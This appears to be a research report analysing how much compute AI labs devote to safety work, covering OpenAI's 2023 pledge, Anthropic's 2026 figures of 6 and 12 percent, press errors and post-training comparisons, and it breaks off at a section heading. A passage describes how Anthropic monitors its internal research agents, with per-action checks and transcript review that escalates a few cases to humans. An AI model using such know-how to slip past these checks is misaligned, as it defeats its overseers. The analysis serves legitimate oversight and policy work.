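The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but others tend to omit them when describing it. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include everything the company would acquire by 2027. The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources without giving a cutoff date. Altman's own post also gave no cutoff date, although he was restating the commitment from "last july".

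"Secured" is ambiguous too. In July 2023, OpenAI could have had contracts to rent chips that weren't yet installed. If those count, the base is larger than the capacity it was using. Epoch AI's estimate of 103,000 H100-equivalents is for the end of that year, after almost six more months of growth, so the capacity in use when OpenAI made the pledge may have been lower. The calculations below use 103,000 because there is no better public estimate.

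The schedule is just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year adding up to 20. It could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These schedules commit different amounts of compute. A lab can promise to set aside a fifth of its chips for as long as the pledge lasts, which amounts to 20,600 H100-equivalents running for four years. Or it can promise a fifth of the computing its 2023 chips could do in one year. Spread evenly over the four years, that keeps 5,150 H100-equivalents running and provides a quarter as much compute in total.

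### What growth did to the pledge

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. A pledge fixed to the 2023 capacity becomes a much smaller share of the total over that period.

| What OpenAI might have promised | H100-equivalents for the pledge, end of 2025 | Share of capacity, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
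|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever capacity it has at the time | 348,600 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, set aside for all four years | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1,030 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |

Someone who had seen only the headlines might expect the top row. The pledge's original wording fits the other three rows better, and under those OpenAI could keep its promise by devoting about 1 percent of its compute, or much less, to the pledged work.

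The 1.2 percent is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had between about 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which puts the share between 0.9 and 1.6 percent if the 2023 figure is right. The share also depends on the unit. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the fleet's electrical power grew less than its computing capacity, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in those two years. A fifth of the 2023 power is about 2.1 percent of the 2025 power.

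The share of OpenAI's compute that those chips represent has probably fallen further since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If capacity also triples, the chips set aside in 2023 will be about 0.4 percent of the total by the end of 2026. Those chips will also be old, and models have grown since 2023, so some experiments on the newest models may not run well on them. A lab could meet a promise about its 2023 compute with the kind of hardware the New Yorker described.

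OpenAI may also have passed the pledged amount without trying to. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety, and 20,600 H100-equivalents is not much compute for a company of its present size.

### Did OpenAI break it?

The reported 1 to 2 percent and the promised 20 percent may be shares of different totals, so the team may have received more than a tenth of what it was promised. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady rate during 2024, it reached about 179,000 H100-equivalents by May, when the team closed. A fifth of the 2023 stock would by then have been about 12 percent of capacity. A team with 1 to 2 percent of capacity would have had 1,800 to 3,600 H100-equivalents.

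That is far below the 20,600 that OpenAI would have set aside under the most generous reading of its original wording, and below the 5,150 needed for an even 5 percent a year. It is still more than the 1,030 required by a schedule starting at 1 percent. Such a schedule has some logic, since a team that plans to build an automated researcher and then run it at scale will need most of its compute late.

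Kahn reports that the team had no timetable and no agreed way to count its compute, and that managers turned down its requests while it was far below 20 percent on any obvious reading. The lack of a timetable weakens the argument that the compute was scheduled for late in the four years. OpenAI used the pledge to recruit researchers, and this treatment of the team seems to break its spirit. It is still unclear whether OpenAI has broken the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company counts work by other teams, for which it has published no totals.

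### A pledge that outsiders could check

Suppose OpenAI had written this in 2023 instead:

> In every quarter from October 2023 to June 2027, work on aligning superintelligent systems will use at least 5 percent of the chip time OpenAI uses, measured in H100-equivalent hours. Within a month of the end of each quarter, we will publish both totals, with a list of the projects we counted and the hours of chip time we refused them.

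This version of the pledge specifies the total and lets it grow with the company. It sets a minimum for each quarter, so OpenAI couldn't postpone everything to the last year. It measures chip time used, so idle capacity labelled as safety doesn't count. Its purpose excludes ordinary refusal training and the screening of customers' requests. Work counts regardless of which team does it, so a reorganisation wouldn't affect what qualifies. The list of projects would let readers object to doubtful cases, such as a run that mainly improved a product.

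Refused hours help distinguish between two explanations for low use. If the researchers used 3 percent of the compute and the company refused nothing, they probably lacked people or ideas, and forcing them to use 5 percent would waste compute. If they asked for 8 percent and got only 3, the company gave other work priority.

A five percent pledge would have been larger than the 20 percent pledge by the end of 2025. Assuming all chips were equally busy, it would have come to about 87,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times as much as 20 percent of the 2023 stock. Outsiders would still have needed a way to confirm the published totals. But the first report would have been due in January 2024, four months before the team closed. If the team was as short of compute as Kahn's sources describe, OpenAI would have had to either report the shortage or publish a false number.

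## The shares Anthropic and OpenAI gave in 2026

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published two figures for the share of its research compute that went to safety work between 13 and 20 July. The share was about 6 percent across all research and about 12 percent within research led by AI agents. Both figures describe compute already used, so they avoid most of the doubts about totals and schedules that surround OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

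In the same release, Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude does and how closely the company watches its agents. Infobae quotes Anthropic as saying it published the information because a better understanding of how labs produce models makes it easier to connect inputs such as compute with results such as capabilities. Anthropic also discussed two policies that would depend on compute figures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A lab could reserve some compute for safety work or limit the share available to its AI research agents.

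### What the 6 percent includes

Reports of the disclosure differ slightly on how Anthropic counted mixed work. According to Soni, Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, which implies that it sorted projects by their main purpose. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a stricter rule that leaves out any work promoting both, so a project that was 80 percent about safety would add nothing to the 6 percent. Soni's version is probably closer to what Anthropic did, because a reporter is more likely to drop the word "equally" than to add it.

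Anthropic calls its figures conservative. They do leave out evenly mixed work, but a main-purpose rule also counts the capability part of projects that are mainly about safety. If the 6 units in every 100 all came from projects that were two-thirds about safety, dividing each project by purpose would leave only 4. Anthropic would then need 4 units of evenly mixed work, counted at half, to get back to 6. It may well have more than that, since general human-feedback training could fall into this class, so its description is plausible. But the news reports don't give the amount of evenly mixed work, so readers can't work out the share under another rule.

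Anthropic also left out the compute for its safety classifiers, which 凤凰网 describes as a separate portion. This is reasonable for classifiers that screen customers' requests, because the total also excludes the compute used to serve customers.

It is less clear whether the 6 percent includes the monitors that watch Anthropic's own agents. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. One set of monitors checks each action before the agent carries it out. Another reads finished transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. If Anthropic treated these monitors as classifiers and left them out, the 6 percent understates the compute it uses to keep its research safe. If it included them, some of the 6 percent goes to supervising capability research.

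The total is compute for AI research and development. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, explains that Anthropic first took a snapshot of how it used all its compute, then calculated safety's share of the research part. This total depends on how a lab counts internal inference. Research agents run on Claude, and a lab that logged their work as internal inference, as Dean and Larsen propose, might leave it out of research compute. Suppose agents and rollouts used 30 of the 100 units, including 1 of the 6 units for safety. Leaving them out would raise safety's share from 6 percent to 7.1 percent (5 of 70 units).

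### How Anthropic might have labelled the jobs

凤凰网 describes a detailed classification procedure, but Anthropic used it to measure automation. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a six-step scale. At the top step, AI does the work with no human involvement. One step below, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervise.

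This procedure sorts tasks by who does them, whereas calculating a safety share requires sorting compute by purpose. The same taxonomy might help with that, but none of the news reports links it to the safety shares. They also don't explain whether researchers labelled their own jobs, Claude labelled them, or the labels came from team names.

The labelling method matters because safety is a small share of the total, so mislabelling even a little of the other work as safety can inflate that share substantially. Suppose the true share is 6 percent, and the labeller misses a tenth of the safety work and counts 2 percent of everything else as safety. The missed work subtracts 0.6 percentage points and the mislabelled work adds about 1.9, so the lab reports 7.3 percent, which is more than a fifth too high. Checking a random sample of jobs by hand would reveal errors of this size, and Anthropic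 could publish the error rates with the share.

### Why AI-led research has a higher share

The two percentages together limit the share of research compute that AI-led research can have used. If AI-led research used A of every 100 units, its safety work used 0.12 × A units. That can't exceed the 6 units used by all safety work, so A was at most 50. Allowing for rounding in the percentages raises the limit to about 57.

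Below that limit, several divisions fit the published numbers. If AI-led research took 20 units, 2.4 of them were safety work, as were 3.6 (4.5 percent) of the other 80. If it took 40 units, 4.8 of them were safety work, as were 1.2 (2 percent) of the other 60.

The 12 percent may reflect the kind of job that agents do at least as much as any preference at Anthropic for directing them towards safety. The largest training runs use a lot of compute on capability, and people probably still direct them, which would lower the safety share of human-directed compute. Suppose such runs took 40 of the 100 units and included no safety work. Safety would then be 10 percent of all the remaining research, whether people or agents did it.

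Readers also can't work out how much compute AI-led research used from Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26 percent of its research work. That figure measures work in August, while the safety shares measure compute in one week of July. Editing a data file and managing a large experiment could have similar weight in a measure of Claude's work but use vastly different numbers of GPU-hours.

### What the press made of it

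Soni's Reuters report distinguished the two totals, giving 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and 12 percent for "research carried out by AI itself". The arithmetic is right, but the second phrase is slightly imprecise because Anthropic found no part of the measured work in which Claude was fully autonomous. Infobae, 凤凰网 and Globes give the same two shares.

Ghaffary's Bloomberg report changed both the total and the type of safety work. It also turned the two figures into a range of 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done". The share for all research was 6 percent. The 12 percent applies to a part of that research and is already included in the 6. The qualification preserves part of this meaning, but the range suggests that the company's overall share lies between the two figures, perhaps around 9 percent. The mention of "safety monitoring" may have come from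 the release's section on supervising agents, which was about monitoring.

EconoTimes made a different mistake by reporting that AI-led research accounted for about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. The other four accounts give safety's share of AI-led research but not how much of the research compute was AI-led. If EconoTimes' version were correct, safety's share of AI-led research could be anything from zero to half.

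The mistake would matter to anyone designing a limit on AI research agents, one of the two policies that Anthropic discussed. A regulator who believed that agents used 12 percent of research compute might think a 15 percent limit wouldn't affect current practice. If agents actually used 40 percent, the limit would force the lab to cut the agents' compute by more than half.

### One week in July

Anthropic intends to publish the measurements regularly. Globes quotes its promise to continue, and Soni reports the same plan. EconoTimes was still using the July shares on 25 October, and press accounts of Anthropic's late-November announcements contain no newer ones. One week of data can't show a trend, and that week may have been unusual.

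The measurements are also still prototypes. According to 凤凰网, comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor figures like these.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a November report that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to the summary in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half, because companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more compute when they become more productive. His argument also affects how to interpret a safety share. If research compute doubles while safety's share stays at 6 percent, safety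 and capability research each get twice as much compute.

### OpenAI's reported shift

The evidence for OpenAI's figure is weaker. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, reportedly told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that 5 to 10 percent of compute had moved from training new models to safety, but this is unconfirmed. Heath had reported in August that OpenAI was moving resources towards safety, which makes a shift towards safety credible but doesn't confirm its size.

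Even if the figure is right, it gives only the change in OpenAI's safety share, not the share itself. A lab that started at 1 percent and added 5 to 10 percentage points would end at 6 to 11 percent, while one that started at 10 percent would end at 15 to 20 percent. Comparing OpenAI's 5 to 10 points with Anthropic's 6 percent therefore doesn't show that the companies are about equal or that OpenAI is ahead.

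It is also unclear which total the percentage refers to. If a lab uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for research, and 30 of those 50 to train new models, a 10 percent shift could mean 10, 5 or 3 units.

How long the shift lasted matters just as much. If 10 units in every 100 moved to safety only for the two weeks of OpenAI's summer pause, the year's average safety share would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. If the move was permanent, the share in later years would be the full 10 points higher.

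Some of the compute may have gone to monitoring. If monitoring adds the 20 percent overhead that Constantin reported, monitoring a quarter of the lab's compute could account for the lower end of the reported shift without an increase in safety research or training.

A shift of this size would probably slow capability research only slightly. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, cutting capability research's compute by 5 percent slows progress by about 2 percent, and cutting it by 10 percent slows progress by about 5 percent. These numbers depend on the assumed exponents, and moving researchers to safety as well would slow progress more.

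Earlier in the year, Chen had said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". He was disputing the account of ten current and former employees in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), who described a shift of resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those working on other kinds of models were often refused or given too little to test their ideas.

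Long-term research could be almost entirely about capability, so that isn't a safety share. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's judgement that all research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Chen may have meant the majority of research compute, or he may have defined long-term research broadly. It is also unclear whether his reported safety figure is a share of all compute or only of research compute.

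### Statements without a percentage

Five days before the July shares appeared, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He counted studying and addressing the risks, informing the public and arguing for regulation among these efforts. Much of this work needs people and very little compute, so a 6 percent share of research compute doesn't contradict him. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a draft bill. One is about massive internal spending on compute to accelerate AI research. The 6 percent share is consistent with this complaint too, since by Anthropic's own count up to 94 percent of its research compute went to work that was not mainly about safety.

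*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, and announces several decisions about Anthropic's resources. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (マイナビニュース, 2026), a Japanese news report, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over the preceding months, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes more than 100 people as already reassigned, which seems to combine the completed and planned moves.

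These people came from the teams that use the most chips, and some of their new projects may need a lot of compute too. But the number of people moved doesn't determine the amount of compute moved. One engineer can run an experiment on thousands of chips, while a hundred engineers fixing security flaws may need almost none.

Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Smaller research projects continued. How the delay affected the safety share depends on what Anthropic did with the freed chips. Suppose the run would have used 30 of 100 units of research compute, in a period when safety used 6. If the chips stayed idle, safety's share would rise to 6 of 70 units, or 8.6 percent, with no additional safety work. If smaller capability experiments used them, the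 share would stay at 6 percent. If Anthropic gave them all to safety, it would reach 36 percent.

A third measure gives safety and security researchers a head start with new models. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security researchers may use the model during that time, once the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The measure doesn't limit the compute that capability researchers can use with older models. It also requires Anthropic to decide which projects are safety research. If the rule from September applied, a project that served safety and capability equally would have to wait.

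The published share may never include some of the alignment work announced in November. マイナビニュース reports that Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to improve alignment. Better environments can also teach a model to do its tasks well, and a revision that served both aims equally would count as capability work.

thezvi has a broader objection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Amodei's position depends on the idea that good operations and a moderate amount of caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that idea is wrong, moving more people and chips to safety might not be enough.

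Globes reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Altman also argued that companies could pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary. Neither position commits a lab to devoting a particular share of compute to safety.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published the share of their compute that goes to safety. Meta has said that most of its compute serves users, but this describes the split between products and research and is compatible with almost any amount of safety work.

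| Claim | Numerator | Total | Period | Attribution rule | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge: 20% | Aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI later described as safety efforts in general | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, with no schedule | None stated | No known outside check |
| OpenAI's monitoring: about 20% | Monitors for internal work | The inference they monitor | Estimate from August 2026 | None needed for monitors alone | OpenAI's own estimate |
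| Anthropic: about 6% | Safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, without classifiers | Research compute | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Evenly mixed work counts as capability | Anthropic's own measurement, with outside evaluators planned |
| Anthropic: about 12% | Safety work within AI-led research | Compute for AI-led research | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Evenly mixed work counts as capability | Anthropic's own measurement, with outside evaluators planned |
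| OpenAI's shift: 5 to 10%, unconfirmed | Compute moved from training new models to safety | Unclear | Unclear, reportedly stated in September 2026 | Unknown | No known outside check |

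## How safety compute compares with post-training budgets

Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is the easiest published figure to compare with post-training, because it measures compute already used and is a share of a stated total. Anthropic hasn't published post-training's share of the same total, so it has to be estimated from reports on open-weight models, a few hints from closed labs, and outside estimates of how companies divide their research spending. The resulting estimates of safety compute range from an eighth of the post-training budget to several times that budget. They differ mostly because some count the experiments behind a model as part of the budget and others count only its final run.

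### How large post-training has become

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model had taken about 2.79 million GPU-hours, of which post-training took about 5,000, or less than 0.2 percent. The total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and probably also the compute a separate DeepSeek model used to generate V3's reasoning examples.

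A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3's pre-trained base and trained to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. This post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, roughly 5 percent as many as V3's pre-training. About 41,000 of those hours went to R1, about 101,000 to an experimental predecessor called R1-Zero, and the rest to preparing fine-tuning data. If DeepSeek had reported only the hours for the released model, its figure would have been less than a third of the total.

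DeepSeek said that post-training for V3.2, released in December 2025, cost more than 10 percent as much as pre-training. It gave no GPU-hours, and V3.2 continues from an earlier model, so it isn't clear which pre-training the 10 percent refers to.

xAI has claimed the highest ratio. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. The chart had no units, so it gives a proportion without an amount.

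Post-training compute varies widely across reports from 2026. EngGPT2's post-training used 1.6 percent of its GPU-hours and included no reinforcement learning. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run for Beam used about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks, or about 7.1 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. If a GB300 counts as 2.53 H100s, the value Epoch AI gives the similar GB200, that run used more than six times as many H100-equivalent hours as all of V3's training. The 7.1 million GPU-hours exclude Beam's alignment teacher, the fine-tuning of both teachers and the final imitation stage.

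No closed lab appears to publish the total compute it uses for post-training. xAI's chart comes closest. Anthropic's filing for its share sale doesn't separate post-training from other research, and Gan quotes the company as assessing its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

### Final runs are a small part of research

Post-training makes up a different share of a model's training compute than of a lab's research compute, because most research compute never goes into a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share used for final runs at three companies, counting both the pre-training and the post-training of released models. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

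MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. They estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's training FLOP to GPU-hours with an assumed utilization, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later, since a company pays for the compute months before a model comes out.

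| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Final runs, estimated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12 percent. Z.ai's spending total covers only fees for rented compute, so its true share could be lower than 12.3 percent. The three companies differ greatly in size and business, which makes it more likely that other labs also use most of their research compute outside final training runs.

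These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail or wait for someone to look at the results. The final runs' share of FLOP would therefore be higher than their share of spending.

The estimates are also sensitive to the utilization assumed for reinforcement learning. In their main text, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pre-training and fine-tuning and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning, which would roughly triple its cost. Utilization also affects how to read xAI's chart. If Grok 4 used equal FLOP for pre-training and reinforcement learning, with 25 percent utilization for pre-training and 10 percent for reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning took 71 percent of the GPU-hours.

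In 2024, at most roughly 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research spending could have gone to post-training released models. This limit may be out of date, because OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and reinforcement learning has grown across labs.

### Safety compared with the final run

Suppose final runs take 10 percent of a lab's research compute, close to OpenAI's share in 2024. If post-training uses r times as much compute as pre-training, then

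post-training's share of research compute = 10% × r ÷ (1 + r)

The table applies this to the ratios that DeepSeek and xAI disclosed and compares the results with a safety share of 6 percent.

| Post-training relative to pre-training | Final post-training's share of research compute | Safety compute at 6%, relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.02% | About 300 times |
| 5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.5% | 12 times |
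| 10% (DeepSeek-V3.2, at least) | 0.9% | 6.6 times |
| 100% (Grok 4, roughly) | 5% | 1.2 times |

In every row, the lab uses more compute on safety than on post-training the model it releases. No single lab supplied all the numbers, so the comparison only illustrates scale. It also doesn't show that labs put safety first, because the 6 percent includes safety experiments, tests and abandoned ideas, while the post-training figures exclude most work of this kind.

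A fairer comparison with the final run would include only the safety training that went into the released model. For Olmo 3, safety made up about 2 percent of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compute, if compute is assumed to be proportional to the number of prompts. At that rate, a lab whose final post-training took 5 percent of research compute would use 0.1 percent of research compute to train the released model on safety. The same lab could truthfully report that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety if it also counted safety work that wasn't part of that training.

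### Safety compared with all post-training research

The other way to make the two comparable is to count all the compute a lab uses to develop its post-training, including trial runs, failed runs, data generation, and tests of new ways to score rollouts. This total is better for judging how a lab divides its efforts, because the safety share includes the same kinds of work. There is no good public estimate of this total for any frontier lab.

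Post-training could take a large share of research compute. If final runs take about a tenth, nine-tenths is left for other work, and a lot of that could involve reinforcement learning. Post-training shares of 10, 30 and 50 percent all seem possible. If safety takes 6 percent of research compute, it would equal 60, 20 or 12 percent of the post-training budget, respectively.

Even these ratios compare categories that partly overlap. Safety compute includes interpretability, evaluations and other work that isn't post-training, while post-training includes refusal training and other safety work, so some compute is counted on both sides of the ratio. Suppose post-training takes 30 units, including 2 of the 6 safety units. Safety and post-training together then take 34 percent of research compute, not 36, because the 2 shared units should be counted only once.

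Mixed training also complicates the comparison, because Anthropic's figure leaves out work that serves safety and capability equally, and much of that work could be post-training, such as learning from human preferences. In the next table, the post-training budget contains the 2 units of safety training and another 5 units of evenly mixed work (both numbers are invented).

| Post-training's share of research compute | All safety compute ÷ post-training | Safety post-training ÷ post-training | The same, plus half of evenly mixed work |
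|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| 30% | 20% | 6.7% | 15% |
| 50% | 12% | 4% | 9% |

The second column compares the size of two budgets, and the third gives the share of post-training that is mainly about safety. A claim that a lab's safety work is "20 percent of post-training" could mean either one, and the underlying budgets would be very different. The last column would exceed the second only if post-training included more than 8 units of evenly mixed work, counted at half. That is impossible with a post-training budget of 10 units, because 2 of them are already safety training, but possible with a larger budget.

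The 6 percent figure is also less precise than it looks in these calculations. Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for a single week. If the true share were 4 or 8 percent, and post-training took 30 percent of research compute, safety compute would equal 13 or 27 percent of the post-training budget.

### How many chips 6 percent is

Converting the 6 percent into a number of chips requires estimates of Anthropic's total compute and the share that goes to research.

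By Gan's reading of Anthropic's filing, at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. The 73 percent includes spending on free users, which Tom's Hardware left out when it calculated 66 percent. Both figures include Anthropic's own use of Claude. It is unclear how much of that use supports research, so the share spent on research could be lower than either figure.

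Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 842,000 to 1.717 million. The main evidence is an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have wanted its rival to look small, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this figure than in OpenAI's account of its own capacity.

To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of it. They provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 977 for the Nvidia and Google chips that made up the rest. With 1,380 megawatts, 52 percent of it for Trainium2, this gives

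1,380 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million

Some independent evidence supports a number of this size. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that a site in Mississippi that probably serves the company held another 200,000. Anthropic also rents chips elsewhere. But it reportedly spent only about 42 percent as much on cloud compute in 2025 as OpenAI did, which is hard to reconcile with a memo that puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier and more tentative analysis, had estimated only that the number was 1 million or more.

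If all 73 percent went to research, Anthropic had about 869,000 H100-equivalents for research, and 6 percent of that is about 52,000. Varying only capacity across its range gives 37,000 to 75,000. Using 66 percent instead of 73 gives about 47,000. The 52,000 figure is on the high side if a good part of the 73 percent served free users or other non-research purposes, but it isn't a strict maximum because the 73 percent is a lower bound.

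Under the same assumptions, a post-training budget of 10, 30 or 50 percent of research compute would be about 87,000, 261,000 or 434,000 H100-equivalents.

The inputs also come from different dates. The capacity estimate is for December 2025, the spending split covers January to June 2026, and the safety share covers a week in July. Gan calculates from the filing that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which means it doubled about every six months. If capacity grew at the same rate, 6 percent of research compute in July was more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

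Spending then accelerated again. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the nine months to September rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also returned to an operating loss that quarter. The filing wasn't final yet, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

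Some of the extra money bought fewer chips per dollar than before. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, a price that Epoch AI thinks may include a large premium. A count of the chips Anthropic was using in July would be better than any adjustment of the December estimate.

In four weeks, 52,000 H100-equivalents would provide about 35 million H100-equivalent hours, roughly twice what Reflection used for Beam's main reinforcement learning run. They could supply the GPU-hours for all of DeepSeek-V3's training in a little over two days. Even a small share of a frontier lab's compute can therefore exceed another company's entire post-training budget. The absolute amount matters more for judging how much safety research is possible, while the share is more useful for judging a lab's priorities or whether its safety work is keeping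 up with its capability research.

### Proposed norms

The best-known proposal for how much labs should spend on safety is in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024). According to Gan, Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is less than a fifth of that share.

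The two figures measure different things, however. A research budget includes salaries, so if a lab has many safety researchers who use few chips, safety's share of its budget could be closer to a third than safety's share of its compute. "Ethical use" may also cover work that Anthropic didn't count. Anthropic's rule for mixed work gives a lower figure than a rule that counted part of it as safety would.

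Applied to compute, the norm would require a lab that spends 6 of every 100 research units on safety to move about 27 more to it. If post-training used 30 units, none of them for safety, and the lab took all 27 from there, post-training would have only 3 left. In practice, the lab would probably also cut pre-training and other capability research, or shift some compute from serving customers to research.

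Governments haven't adopted such a norm. Gan points out that the White House accord signed by six AI and chip companies in September 2026 provides for monitoring, auditors and board oversight but doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research.

Gan's model starts with 50 percent of all compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to serving customers. The 5 percent is an assumption. Gan cites Anthropic's 6 percent figure as related evidence, but that is a share of research compute, not of all compute. In Gan's model, safety is 9.1 percent of research compute (5 of 55 percentage points). Anthropic's 6 percent equals 4.4 percent of its total compute, if research takes 73 percent of that total.

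In the model, a regulator chooses where to get extra safety compute to reduce the chance that people lose control of AI during 18 months of rapid progress. It can take compute from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. Taking it from research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but people also live with each level of risk for longer.

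In the main case, customers may give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise receive over the period. If they provide all the extra compute, safety can rise from 5 percent of the total to a constant 14.8 percent. Whether capability research should also contribute depends partly on how much compute it already uses and how much of the compute it frees at the end can serve customers. When research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, using some of it for safety causes little delay, and Gan finds that this requires less sacrifice than taking compute from customers. Anthropic's 73 percent would put it above that level, but this is uncertain because the figure includes free users and internal use.

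| Level of safety compute | Share of research compute | Share of all compute | H100-equivalents at Anthropic's December 2025 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July 2026 figure | 6% | 4.4% | 52,000 |
| Gan's starting assumption | 9.1% | 5% | 60,000 |
| Gan's constant share, paid for by customers | 22.8% | 14.8% | 176,000 |
| A third of research compute | 33.3% | 24.3% | 290,000 |

The first and last rows assume that research takes 73 percent of compute, while the middle two use Gan's own divisions.

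Gan's 14.8 percent is the share that the chosen limit on customers' losses allows, not a recommended minimum. A higher limit would give a higher share. The underlying risk estimates come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario.

### Whether a larger share buys more safety

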